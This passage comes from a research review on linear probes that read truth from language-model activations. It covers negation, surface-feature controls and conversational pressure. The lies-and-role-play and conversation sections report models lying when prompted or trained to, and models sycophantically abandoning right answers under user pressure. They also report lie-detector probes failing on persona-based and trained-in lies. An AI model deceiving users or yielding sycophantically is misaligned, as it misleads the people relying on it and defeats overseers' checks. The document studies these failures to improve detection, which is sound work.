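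The example also shows when a probe trained on affirmative statements will work on negated ones. The true-minus-false difference is t_A = (1, 2) for affirmative statements and t_N = (1, −2) for negated ones. Their sum, (2, 0), points along the general direction, and t_A − t_N = (0, 4) points along the polarity-sensitive one. A probe with w = t_A gives true negated statements higher weighted sums than false ones, on average, only if t_A · t_N is positive. Here the product is 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe fails. When the general and polarity-sensitive signals are at right angles, the product is positive exactly when the general signal is larger.

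Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured these quantities in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cosine between t_A and t_N, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.415, compared with −0.6 in the example. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but only 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts.

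Vicidomini also searched for the strongest direction in the differences between true and false statements, without using labels for which statements were negated. The result was close to the polarity-sensitive direction (cosine 0.959) but not to the general one (0.157). The strongest difference between true and false statements in a model's activations therefore does not always track truth.

Bürger and colleagues turned their account into a readout, which *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out step by step:

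1. Subtract the average activations from those of every statement.
2. Fit a truth direction to affirmative and negated statements together, using least squares.
3. Fit a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, using logistic regression.
4. Reduce each statement to its positions along these two directions, and compute the probability from those two numbers.

Bürger and colleagues trained this readout on simple statements, then applied it to 52 scenarios in which a model itself generated lies. Bürger's online summary of *Truth is Universal* reports 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. When a reader asked whether the general direction might be a mixture of several features, Bürger replied that they could not rule this out and would need to test many more kinds of text to be confident.

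### Which models and layers pass

Bao and colleagues argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the negation failure comes from the model rather than the probe. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on the negations of the same statements, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. In the two versions of Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in its instruction-trained version. In the more capable models, the type of probe made little difference.

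This pattern fits Marks and Tegmark's finding about size, but a cutoff of 0.5 is very lenient, since even an AUROC of 0.55 counts as evidence of a consistent truth direction. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model, and the choice of layer can reverse the result.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, these probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they nearly always scored false statements higher than true ones. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled negated statements well.

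The two-direction account explains this change. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional representation of truth as a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature. Bao and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, so their probes might have succeeded on the remaining two topics a few layers later.

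*How Context Shapes Truth* reports a similar pattern in four models when context is added. Truth directions found with and without context were roughly perpendicular in the early layers and converged in the middle layers.

Early layers can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because the three layers they tested all come late in LLaMA 30B. The model's ability or their neural-network probe is a more likely cause. The failure Vicidomini reported occurred in the middle of a network with 1.5 billion parameters, which also suggests that small models may never reach the stage where the general signal is larger. Researchers who want to use a truth probe on negated claims need to test it on those claims at the particular model and layer, because a probe can be nearly perfect on affirmative statements and still fail on negated ones.

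### Logical combinations and questions

Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on the same facts joined by "and" or "or". All four probe types did better than guessing, but on three topics they were notably worse with "or" than with "and". Marks says in a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise* that probes have never transferred well between statements with "or" and other datasets, and that the reason is unclear.

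The same probes, still trained only on statements, also worked on questions paired with answers. Bao and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and TriviaQA. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped, even when three of the five examples were wrong. On MMLU, probes trained on simple statements generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself, apparently because the simple statements gave a cleaner estimate of the truth direction.

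The ranking of answers carried over better than the scale of the scores. On TriviaQA, 55% of the model's sampled answers were right, but the best probe gave 80% of them a score above 0.5, and only 64% of those were right. These figures imply that 93% of the right answers scored above 0.5, but so did about 65% of the wrong ones. A researcher who wants probabilities for a new kind of material would therefore have to recalibrate the probe with labeled examples of it, which are unavailable when nobody can check the claims.

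### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Their probes for simple city statements, taken from layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, carried over well to negations and to conjunctions of two facts. They also did well on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check without counting.

Accuracy dropped sharply when the list had five cities. A probe trained directly on five-city lists reached an AUROC of 0.82, down from near-perfect accuracy, and most of that drop had already appeared with three cities. Training on the two-city version instead did not help, giving an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists.

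Arithmetic showed the same decline. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", did well on those but much worse on equations with two operations, and worse again on equations with three. A probe trained on two-operation equations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-operation ones. Yet the probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on city statements, negations and conjunctions. Arithmetic and geography can therefore share a truth direction if the statements are easy enough to check.

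Adding an instruction to judge the statement raised this average to 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, but transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor. Poulis and colleagues also found that the instruction's effect on the truth direction depended on the cue "Answer" at the end of the prompt. With the instruction but no cue, the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements.

A probe may transfer poorly to hard statements because the model has worked out the answer but represents it along a different direction, or because the model hasn't worked out the answer by the end of the sentence. In the second case, a probe score near 0.5 for "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" would be the right readout. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. They also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and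 no reasoning models, which could write out the steps before judging the equation.

### Lies and role-play

When a model lies or plays a character, the truth of a statement can differ from what the model appears to endorse. Ying and colleagues trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. But on sycophantic answers, where the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user, the AUROC was only about 0.55.

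Training models to be assistants appears to contribute to this failure. Probes trained on the kinds of truth other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, which lack this training. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B.

Ying and colleagues also report an AUROC of about 0.55 when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, but this result is harder to interpret. In that dataset, true statements count as lies because they violate the instruction. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would therefore score 0, and one that perfectly tracked compliance with the instruction would score 1. A result near 0.5 means the probes tracked neither consistently.

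*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models, using personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when the right and wrong answers came from the same persona prompt. If the prompts differ, a probe can appear to detect falsehood when it has only detected the persona.

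Larger models may not solve this. *Did you lie?* tested lie detectors on 31 open models, with up to a trillion parameters, that had been prompted to lie. The detectors worked better on more capable models, but the probes did much worse on models that had learned to lie through training.

### One notion of truth or several

Some researchers conclude from such failures that models represent truth in many separate ways. Orgad and colleagues (2025) and Azizian and colleagues (2025) both found, according to Ying and colleagues, that probes transferred poorly between tasks and that the truth directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. But Poulis and colleagues point out that these two studies used correctness probes, which predict whether a model's own output is correct, rather than truth probes. The signs that a model is about to get a trivia question wrong may well differ from the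 signs of an arithmetic mistake, even if the model represents the truth of statements in a single way.

Perpendicular directions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But if the first activation has a variance of 1 across the test statements and the second a variance of only 0.01, the second hardly affects either probe's scores. Weighting each activation by its variance gives

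(1 × 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) × 0.01) / (1 × 1 + 9 × 0.01) = 0.91/1.09 ≈ 0.83.

The two probes mostly agree on those statements. Ying and colleagues used a measure of this kind that also accounts for correlations between activations. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, including sycophantic answers, and it did well on each. This doesn't show that the model has a single truth signal, because one probe can combine unrelated signals. Suppose the truth of city statements affects only the first activation and the truth of arithmetic statements only the second. A probe with weights w = (1, 1) would classify both correctly.

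A more informative test is to train a probe on some kinds of statement and test it on others. If the model represents truth in a single way that researchers have located badly, more varied training data should improve results on the kinds left out. If it represents truth differently for different kinds of statement, the probe should need labels for each new kind. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer to new tasks, and that the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples.

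One of Vicidomini's results also suggests that probes can fail because their direction was poorly chosen. On a mixture of factual statements and TruthfulQA items, the strongest direction in the true-false differences had an AUROC of only 0.638, while logistic regression reached 0.841. Logistic regression also scores statements along a single direction, so a better direction existed and the first method missed it. Vicidomini instead takes the gap as a sign that the truth direction varies with the material.

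Ying and colleagues defend a middle position, in which some directions work for all kinds of statement, some for several, and some for only one. To test it, they removed the directions that worked on every domain and trained new probes on what remained. Each new probe was accurate on its own domain but close to guessing on the others. However, the remaining signals may not represent truth, because the researchers used a language model to write most of their statements, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced incidental features that correlate with the labels.

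Ying and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses these directions when it answers factual questions. Pushing the activations along most of the domain-specific directions favored the correct answer over an incorrect one, by an average of 0.05 in log-probability. Pushing them along the general direction favored the incorrect answer by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, which is useful for detecting falsehoods but which the model doesn't rely on. However, the effects are small, and the general direction came partly from sycophantic answers, which have little to do with factual recall.

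The best evidence that a model has a single notion of truth would be a direction that both classifies a kind of statement left out of its training and changes the model's answers about those statements. Marks and Tegmark's direction, trained on statements about cities, did both for statements about Spanish words. However, the result covers only simple facts and comes from a dataset where the true statements were also the probable ones.

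## Do probes track truth or surface features?

Probes pick up more than surface features, but surface features can account for much of their accuracy. In some experiments, a classifier given only the words of a question is as accurate as a probe. In others, a probe is more than 20 percentage points more accurate than any such classifier.

Critics make three different charges, and each needs a different test:

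| Charge | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learned a feature that goes with truth in its training data | The true training statements name famous cities and the false ones obscure cities, so the probe scores fame | Compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the words |
| The activations separate true from false only in familiar phrasing | Once "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Poland" contain typos, no probe can tell which is true | Train a new probe on the altered text |
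| The probe reads how hard a question is | Every answer to "Which country is Paris in?" scores 0.9 | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |

Better training data can fix a probe that learned the wrong feature, but no probe can recover a distinction that the activations no longer contain. A probe that tracks difficulty rather than truth may still help someone decide when to trust a model.

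### Typos, odd word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether activations still separate true from false when the text looks strange. They altered statements in five ways:

- one to five typos
- stray punctuation marks, from every 25 characters to every 5
- word order in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have")
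- negation, which reverses whether the statement is true
- machine translation into French or Spanish

The experiments used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets: Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, and question-answer pairs from MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA (a set of science questions).

Haller and colleagues trained new probes for each altered version of a dataset. A frozen probe might fail on misspelled text only because its direction no longer fits. A retrained probe can find a new direction, so if it also fails, the information is probably missing from the activations it reads. They trained a linear probe and a neural network like SAPLMA, and compared both with P(True), which they computed after showing the model six worked examples.

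They measured how unfamiliar a text was by its perplexity, which is 1 divided by the length-adjusted sequence likelihood. "Paris is in France" had a likelihood of 0.0376 in the earlier example, so its perplexity is about 27. For each readout, they fitted a line to AUROC against the average perplexity of each altered dataset. A more negative slope means the readout gets worse faster as the text becomes less familiar.

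In Llama 3.1 8B, all three readouts had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, and all three got worse as perplexity rose. The table gives the slopes for that model and for the 70B version:

| Dataset | Linear, 8B | Neural network, 8B | P(True), 8B | Linear, 70B | Neural network, 70B | P(True), 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
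| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 | −2.14 | −2.22 | −1.36 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −1.42 | −1.77 | −0.73 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 | −3.35 | −5.30 | −0.92 |

In the 8B results on true and false statements, P(True) had the steepest slope, which seems to favor probes, but the gap between it and either probe is less than two standard errors. (The paper's main text reverses the two probe slopes given in its tables.) The probes also had an advantage because they got new labeled examples for every kind of distortion, while P(True) did not.

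In the 70B model, P(True) held up better than both probes on all four datasets. On the true and false statements, P(True) got worse faster than both probes in six of the ten models and more slowly than both in the other four. A readout can also decline slowly because it was poor to begin with. Haller and colleagues therefore left the 1B model out of their comparison of sizes, since its AUROC was only 0.59 on the original text.

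The paper describes the 70B model as the least robust, but slopes are hard to compare between models because each is calculated from that model's own perplexities. Suppose typos lower the AUROC by 0.2 in two models, while average perplexity rises by 400 in one and by 100 in the other. The second slope is four times as steep even though the drop in AUROC is the same. The paper calls its slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope would be a correlation and could not go below −1. Comparing readouts within one model avoids the problem because they share the same perplexities.

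The 70B results also count against the conclusion that the activations had lost the information. P(True) comes from the same model, so if it can still separate true statements from false ones in altered text, the model must be able to work out the difference. The probes may have read the wrong activations. They used the last token of the statement, at whichever of six layers worked best on the original text, and a model might need more layers to process a garbled sentence.

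### Negation and its limits

In Llama 3.1 8B, both retrained probes separated true from false statements in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset about as well when the statements were negated, while the AUROC of P(True) fell noticeably. Haller and colleagues conclude that when a trained probe fails on negated statements, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, the problem is the probe, not the activations.

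That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't give researchers a single readout that works for both affirmative and negated statements. In the earlier example with a general direction and a polarity-sensitive one, a probe trained only on negated statements has w = (1, −2). It correctly ranks "Paris is not in Poland" above "Paris is not in France", but it also incorrectly ranks "Paris is in Poland" above "Paris is in France".

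Translation, by contrast, barely changed perplexity but lowered the neural-network probe's AUROC more than the translated text's perplexity would predict, so unfamiliarity, at least as measured by perplexity, can't be the whole explanation. But Mahaut and colleagues found that the scores of their English-trained probes carried over well to French in the larger models.

On the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, the readouts got worse at nearly the same rate as on the full set, so the damage was not limited to facts the model didn't know. The readouts were also no more stable on more familiar topics. The probe's AUROC fell sharply on US history questions, which had low perplexity, but held up well on sociology and marketing.

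Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their distortions are artificial, and that natural but unusual paraphrases would be a better test if someone could generate them reliably. Few users write sentences with a stray punctuation mark after every fifth character. If a model can't tell what such a sentence says, it should be less confident that the sentence is true, so a lower score would be correct.

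Perplexity is also only a stand-in for how much similar text a model saw in training. The training data for the OLMo family of models is public, so the researchers could check how closely the two are related. Average perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often short sequences from the statements occurred in that data. When the researchers used those counts instead of perplexity, both readouts still got worse on less familiar text, and the probe declined faster than P(True).

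### What the words alone can predict

A text-only classifier shows how much of a probe's accuracy can be matched without access to the model. Such classifiers often use TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word appears in it and gives less weight to words that are common across the texts. A logistic regression on these numbers has no information about word order and no world knowledge, but it can still learn, for example, that models tend to struggle with questions containing "director".

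Ghosh and colleagues used a TF-IDF classifier and, separately, probes on Qwen2.5 models to predict whether a model's ten sampled answers would disagree more than usual. The probes read the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For each model-task pair, the researchers identified the onset layer, which is the earliest tested layer where the probe's AUROC reached 0.65 and stayed at or above that level at the next depth tested.

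In 9 of 11 fact-retrieval combinations, the probe at its onset layer did not beat TF-IDF. For the instruction-trained 7B model on obscure PopQA questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.697, compared with 0.788 for TF-IDF. The probes did better on mathematics, where they scored below TF-IDF in 3 of 13 combinations and tied in 1. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that an early signal in fact retrieval is not evidence that the model has computed anything about the answer.

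Deeper layers looked better. At the best layer for each retrieval combination, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for TF-IDF. But the study guaranteed a lead at the best layer by counting a combination as valid only if the probe beat TF-IDF at some layer. Choosing the best of 21 depths also inflates the probes' average. The probes predicted disagreement, so the result doesn't directly test truth probes.

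*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared correctness probes with the strongest of four controls. One control used TF-IDF, and another used features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned. A third added the question's subject area to those features, and the fourth also added a label for its expected difficulty. The 784 test questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts, and events too recent for the models to know about, so a probe can look accurate just by detecting that a question mentions a recent year.

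For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the strongest control across all questions, and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure ones. Both differences are within the variation between test splits. Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe and the best of four controls. This favors the probe slightly, so margins of a point or two mean little.

On samples from PopQA and TriviaQA with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Llama 3.2 3B's probe beat the strongest control by 21 to 25 points, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen on PopQA. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B changed the margin by less than 2 points. Kazei points instead to a stage of Llama 3's training that teaches the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly. Such training could strengthen an internal signal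 of whether an answer is right, though Kazei did not test this by training a model with and without it.

The same method found a clearer signal for refusals. On questions that the models either refused or got wrong, probes predicted which would happen 7.4 points better than the strongest control in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points better in Gemma 2 2B. A model has to choose whether to refuse before it writes the first word, so its activations must contain information about that choice, but not necessarily about whether its answer will be correct.

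A stricter control tests how much a probe adds to everything a researcher can get from the outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does this by adding hidden states to a combined baseline of output signals. On multiple-choice questions, the hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether an identifier existed in a database, the probes were more accurate but added only 0.002 and 0.004. For Qwen, knowing which identifier the question concerned was enough for an AUROC of 0.98.

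### Difficulty and correctness

The strongest control for difficulty is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin made this comparison with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. In each logic puzzle, the model had to say whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown, given a set of facts and rules. The probe used activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test included only solutions that had not stated an answer by then.

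In Kirin's first test, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. Kirin's second test used 1,164 harder puzzles and a better baseline, which added six facts about each puzzle, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain included zero (−0.006 to 0.109).

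The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, and the baseline did so in 52%. Because both answers in a pair address the same puzzle, difficulty can't fully explain the probe's result. But a TF-IDF classifier that read the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs, so the probe had no advantage over the visible words.

Both classifiers may have been detecting how early an answer reached its conclusion rather than whether it was correct. Across all 237 pairs in the second test, the probe chose the right answer 76% of the time when the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, and 52% of the time otherwise. It also did little better than guessing in two other tests. It chose the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and in 57% of 102 pairs in a closely related model. Both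 confidence intervals include 50%.

Text-only controls become harder to interpret as the classifier gets more capable. A model computes its activations from the text, so a good enough classifier could predict from the text anything that a probe can predict from the activations. Kirin trained DeBERTa, a separate language model, on the same 48 tokens, and it did about as well as the probe on the harder puzzles. This is weaker evidence that the probe tracks surface features than a tie with TF-IDF, because DeBERTa may be able to recognize faulty reasoning.

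In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question whether a given model would answer it correctly. For the baseline, they used probes on other models' activations instead of a text classifier. On standard tests, probes on the model's own activations did no better than this baseline. They suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right. The accuracy of a question-only probe is therefore no evidence that its score represents the model's own confidence.

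Probes may also detect whether a model is recalling something about a subject rather than whether its answer is correct. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false answers that draw on a model's real associations with a subject from false answers that don't. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city closely associated with him. Activations for false answers based on associations largely overlap with those for correct answers, so standard detection methods fail on them. Other false answers form separate clusters and are easy to detect. A probe could therefore give a plausible false answer a high score no matter the wording.

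### Statements about things that don't exist

Most truth probes classify claims only as true or false, so they can't represent cases where a model has no information about a claim. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with invented statements like those in Dies and colleagues' experiments, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

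The researchers allowed three kinds of binary probe to abstain. They used conformal prediction, which sets cut-offs on separate labeled examples so that the set of labels it returns contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. They counted the result as "neither" if the set was empty or held both "true" and "false". The probes still often confidently labeled invented statements true or false.

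A linear probe can do this because its score depends only on where activations fall along one direction. The earlier probe had w = (2, 1) and b = −2.5, and the average activations for its true and false training statements were (2, 1) and (0, 0). A statement about an invented city might have activations of (0, 4), far from both averages. The weighted sum is 4 and adding b leaves 1.5, so the probe gives the statement a score of 0.82.

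Their alternative, sAwMIL, is the three-way probe that Dies and colleagues later used:

1. Collect the activations at every token of each statement.
2. Train three linear classifiers, which separate true statements from all others, false from all others, and "neither" from all others. Each one first finds the tokens that best identify its category, then trains again on those tokens. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" can qualify, because the statement makes no claim before that word.
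3. Rescale the three outputs and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1. Outputs of 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither become e²/(e² + e⁰ + e¹) = 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.
4. Apply conformal prediction to find which labels remain plausible.

Across sixteen models, sAwMIL classified statements more accurately than the two-way probes and transferred better to other subjects. Moving the activations along sAwMIL's "true" direction also changed the probability of the correct ending about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of a random ending. The difference was 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' two-direction probe and 0.16 for the mean-difference probe.

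Much of sAwMIL's lead in accuracy probably comes from training on examples of the third category, which the two-way probes never saw. An ordinary three-way classifier on the last token did about as well as sAwMIL on the subject it was trained on, though it transferred less well.

The third category, invented statements, may itself depend on a surface feature. Every invented statement contains a made-up name, so a classifier could recognize unfamiliar strings of letters without detecting a lack of knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their invented statements need further validation, and suggest using real facts from after a model's training. Those statements would contain ordinary names, but the model would have no information about whether they were true.

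"The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models" also argues that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposites, because sAwMIL's "true" and "false" directions aren't exactly opposite. But training each classifier against the other two categories can produce this result by itself. Suppose that, across two activations, true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 3). Subtracting the average of the other two categories from each gives a "true" direction of (1.5, −1.5) and a "false" direction of (−1.5, −1.5). These are perpendicular, even though true and false statements are exact opposites along the first activation.

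### Weak output readouts

A weak output readout can make activations seem to contain more information than the outputs do. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, argued that activations do contain more. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they computed a mean-difference direction from right and wrong answers to fifty questions. For each new multiple-choice question, they then chose the answer whose activations lay furthest along that direction.

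In Llama 3.1 8B, using the direction to choose answers, instead of picking the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, raised accuracy from 46% to 59% on ARC-Challenge and from 29% to 80% on TruthfulQA. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the direction distinguished right from wrong individual answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the log-probability.

This comparison favors the direction, because word frequency and phrasing affect the log-probability of an answer. Labeling the possible answers with letters and using the probability of each letter would give a stronger output readout. TruthfulQA is also a poor test of what activations contain, because its right answers often deny a popular belief, so a text classifier could do well by learning phrases such as "no evidence".

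One of the paper's results also counts against its claim. The researchers had Qwen2.5-1.5B generate five answers to each question in a TriviaQA set, then used the direction to choose among them. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's default answer. Choosing perfectly every time would have reached 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the failure to a difference in format between these answers and those to the fifty training questions, which were short and uniform.

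### What the controls don't explain

Word counts can't explain the best results for truth probes. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" contains the same words as "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one", so TF-IDF can't tell the false statement from the true one. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark's probes also transferred successfully from number comparisons to statements about what Spanish words mean. A word count trained on number comparisons would have learned nothing about whether "carne" means "meat". But the true statements about Spanish words were also the more probable ones, so the probes may have detected how plausible a statement is rather than whether it is true.

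The strongest evidence that correctness probes track more than surface features comes from Kazei's experiments with Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama probe had a large lead over the text-only controls and kept about 83% of it after Kazei removed refusals from the test. When Kazei applied the probe to a different question set without retraining it, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common outcome, while Qwen's and Gemma's probes lost most of theirs. But all of these probes read only the question, so part of the Llama probe's lead could still come from signs of question difficulty too subtle for the controls to capture.

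*The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 for probes and 0.44 to 0.64 for P(True) and the agreement of sampled answers. That gap may overstate the advantage of probes, because output readouts that do little better than guessing may be poor choices for these models. The paper's causal test avoids this problem. Pushing activations along the probe's direction changed error rates by 10.9 percentage points, while pushing them along random directions had no effect. Kazei found no comparable effect in Qwen3-1.7B, where pushing activations either way along the correctness probe's direction gave similar results and changed only a few borderline answers.

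## What happens to the readouts during a conversation?

When a user merely repeated a question to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, P(True) barely changed, verbal confidence fell, and both sequence likelihood and a frozen probe's score rose. Longer conversations can have much larger effects. After a role-play about chakras, another model's answers to questions on that topic reversed, and so did a probe's outputs.

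### When a credence should change

Unlike a reworded question, a conversation can contain evidence. A readout should change when a user quotes an encyclopedia, but not when the user repeats the question or mentions an irrelevant number.

Disagreement is harder to classify. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in its answer, or odds of 9:1. If users are three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, an objection should cut the odds to 3:1 and the credence to 0.75. If they object equally often to both, the credence should stay at 0.9. In most experiments, researchers send the same objection whatever the model answered, so the objection carries no information about whether the answer is right, but that fact isn't available to the model.

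Models often change their answers after such messages. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a user's wrong opinion changed answers that the models had previously got right both before and after the options were swapped. Repeating the opinion over several rounds changed more of them. But a bare challenge and an opposing opinion are different kinds of pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven frontier models and found that their ranking under one was almost unrelated to their ranking under the other.

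### Four readouts in the same dialogues

Tran separated the user's stance from any answer the user supplied. Each dialogue began with a short factual question, and only the user's second message varied. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 TriviaQA questions correctly, or 59.5%. The table shows what happened next:

| User's second message | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Accuracy afterward |
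|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agreement | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Disagreement only | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| Right answer only | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Disagreement and right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| Wrong answer only | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Disagreement and wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

The answer in the message mattered much more than the stance. Stating the right answer without comment fixed 70% of the model's errors, and stating a wrong one made 65% of its right answers wrong, so the model was almost as easy to mislead as to correct. Disagreeing without offering an answer mostly made the model's answers worse. The contrast between supplying the right answer and merely asking again also held in the other models and datasets.

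Tran measured four readouts before and after the second message, using a frozen probe trained on the model's first answers. These are the average changes:

| User's second message | Verbal confidence | Sequence likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agreement | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Disagreement and wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
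| Disagreement and right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The request to answer again is the clearest test of stability because it adds no evidence and changed few answers. P(True) remained stable, at least on average. Sequence likelihood rose, probably because an answer that already appears in the conversation is easy to predict. Verbal confidence fell after every message only in Qwen2.5-7B, where it fell even after messages that raised accuracy. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model, it rose after all four messages.

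The large fall in P(True) came mainly from answers that changed from right to wrong, where P(True) fell by 0.85. The model repeated the user's wrong answer but, when asked, put little probability on that answer being true. A readout of truth should fall when the answer becomes wrong, so this fall is not a sign of instability.

On the 81 answers that were wrong and stayed wrong after the request to answer again, the probe's score rose by 0.38, while P(True) rose by only 0.012. The probe's score also rose, by 0.64, on wrong answers that became right after the user supplied the correct one. A readout of truth should rise only in the second case. Tran concludes that the probe tracked persistence, meaning the answer the model currently holds to, rather than truth.

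"Persistence" is an imperfect name for the pattern, because 14 of the 81 answers that stayed wrong changed between turns, and the probe's score rose by 0.32 on those too. A general upward drift in the probe's scores could look much the same. The average changes imply that scores hardly moved for the 119 answers outside the stay-wrong group, but Tran had trained the probe on the same questions, so it already scored the right answers near 1 and they had almost no room to rise.

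When Tran tested the probe on the same questions used to train it, the score for answers that stayed wrong rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Tran then trained the probe on some questions and tested it on others. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score still rose by 0.32. Results on Llama-3-8B gave some support, with a rise of 0.20 after Tran cut repeated text from its answers. The result did not hold on the other four models. In Qwen2-7B, the rise shrank to 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. The score fell in Mistral 7B and Phi-4. In Qwen2.5-14B, it fell after a request to answer again but rose after agreement.

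Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels showed almost no rise on Qwen2.5-7B. This rules out a drift that would move any probe, but not a drift along this probe's direction. The finding is also exploratory, because Tran noticed the pattern after preregistering two other hypotheses, neither of which met its pass mark.

Pressing a wrong answer also changed how well the readouts worked. The next table covers 195 of the questions, with the probe tested on questions outside its training set:

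| Readout | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
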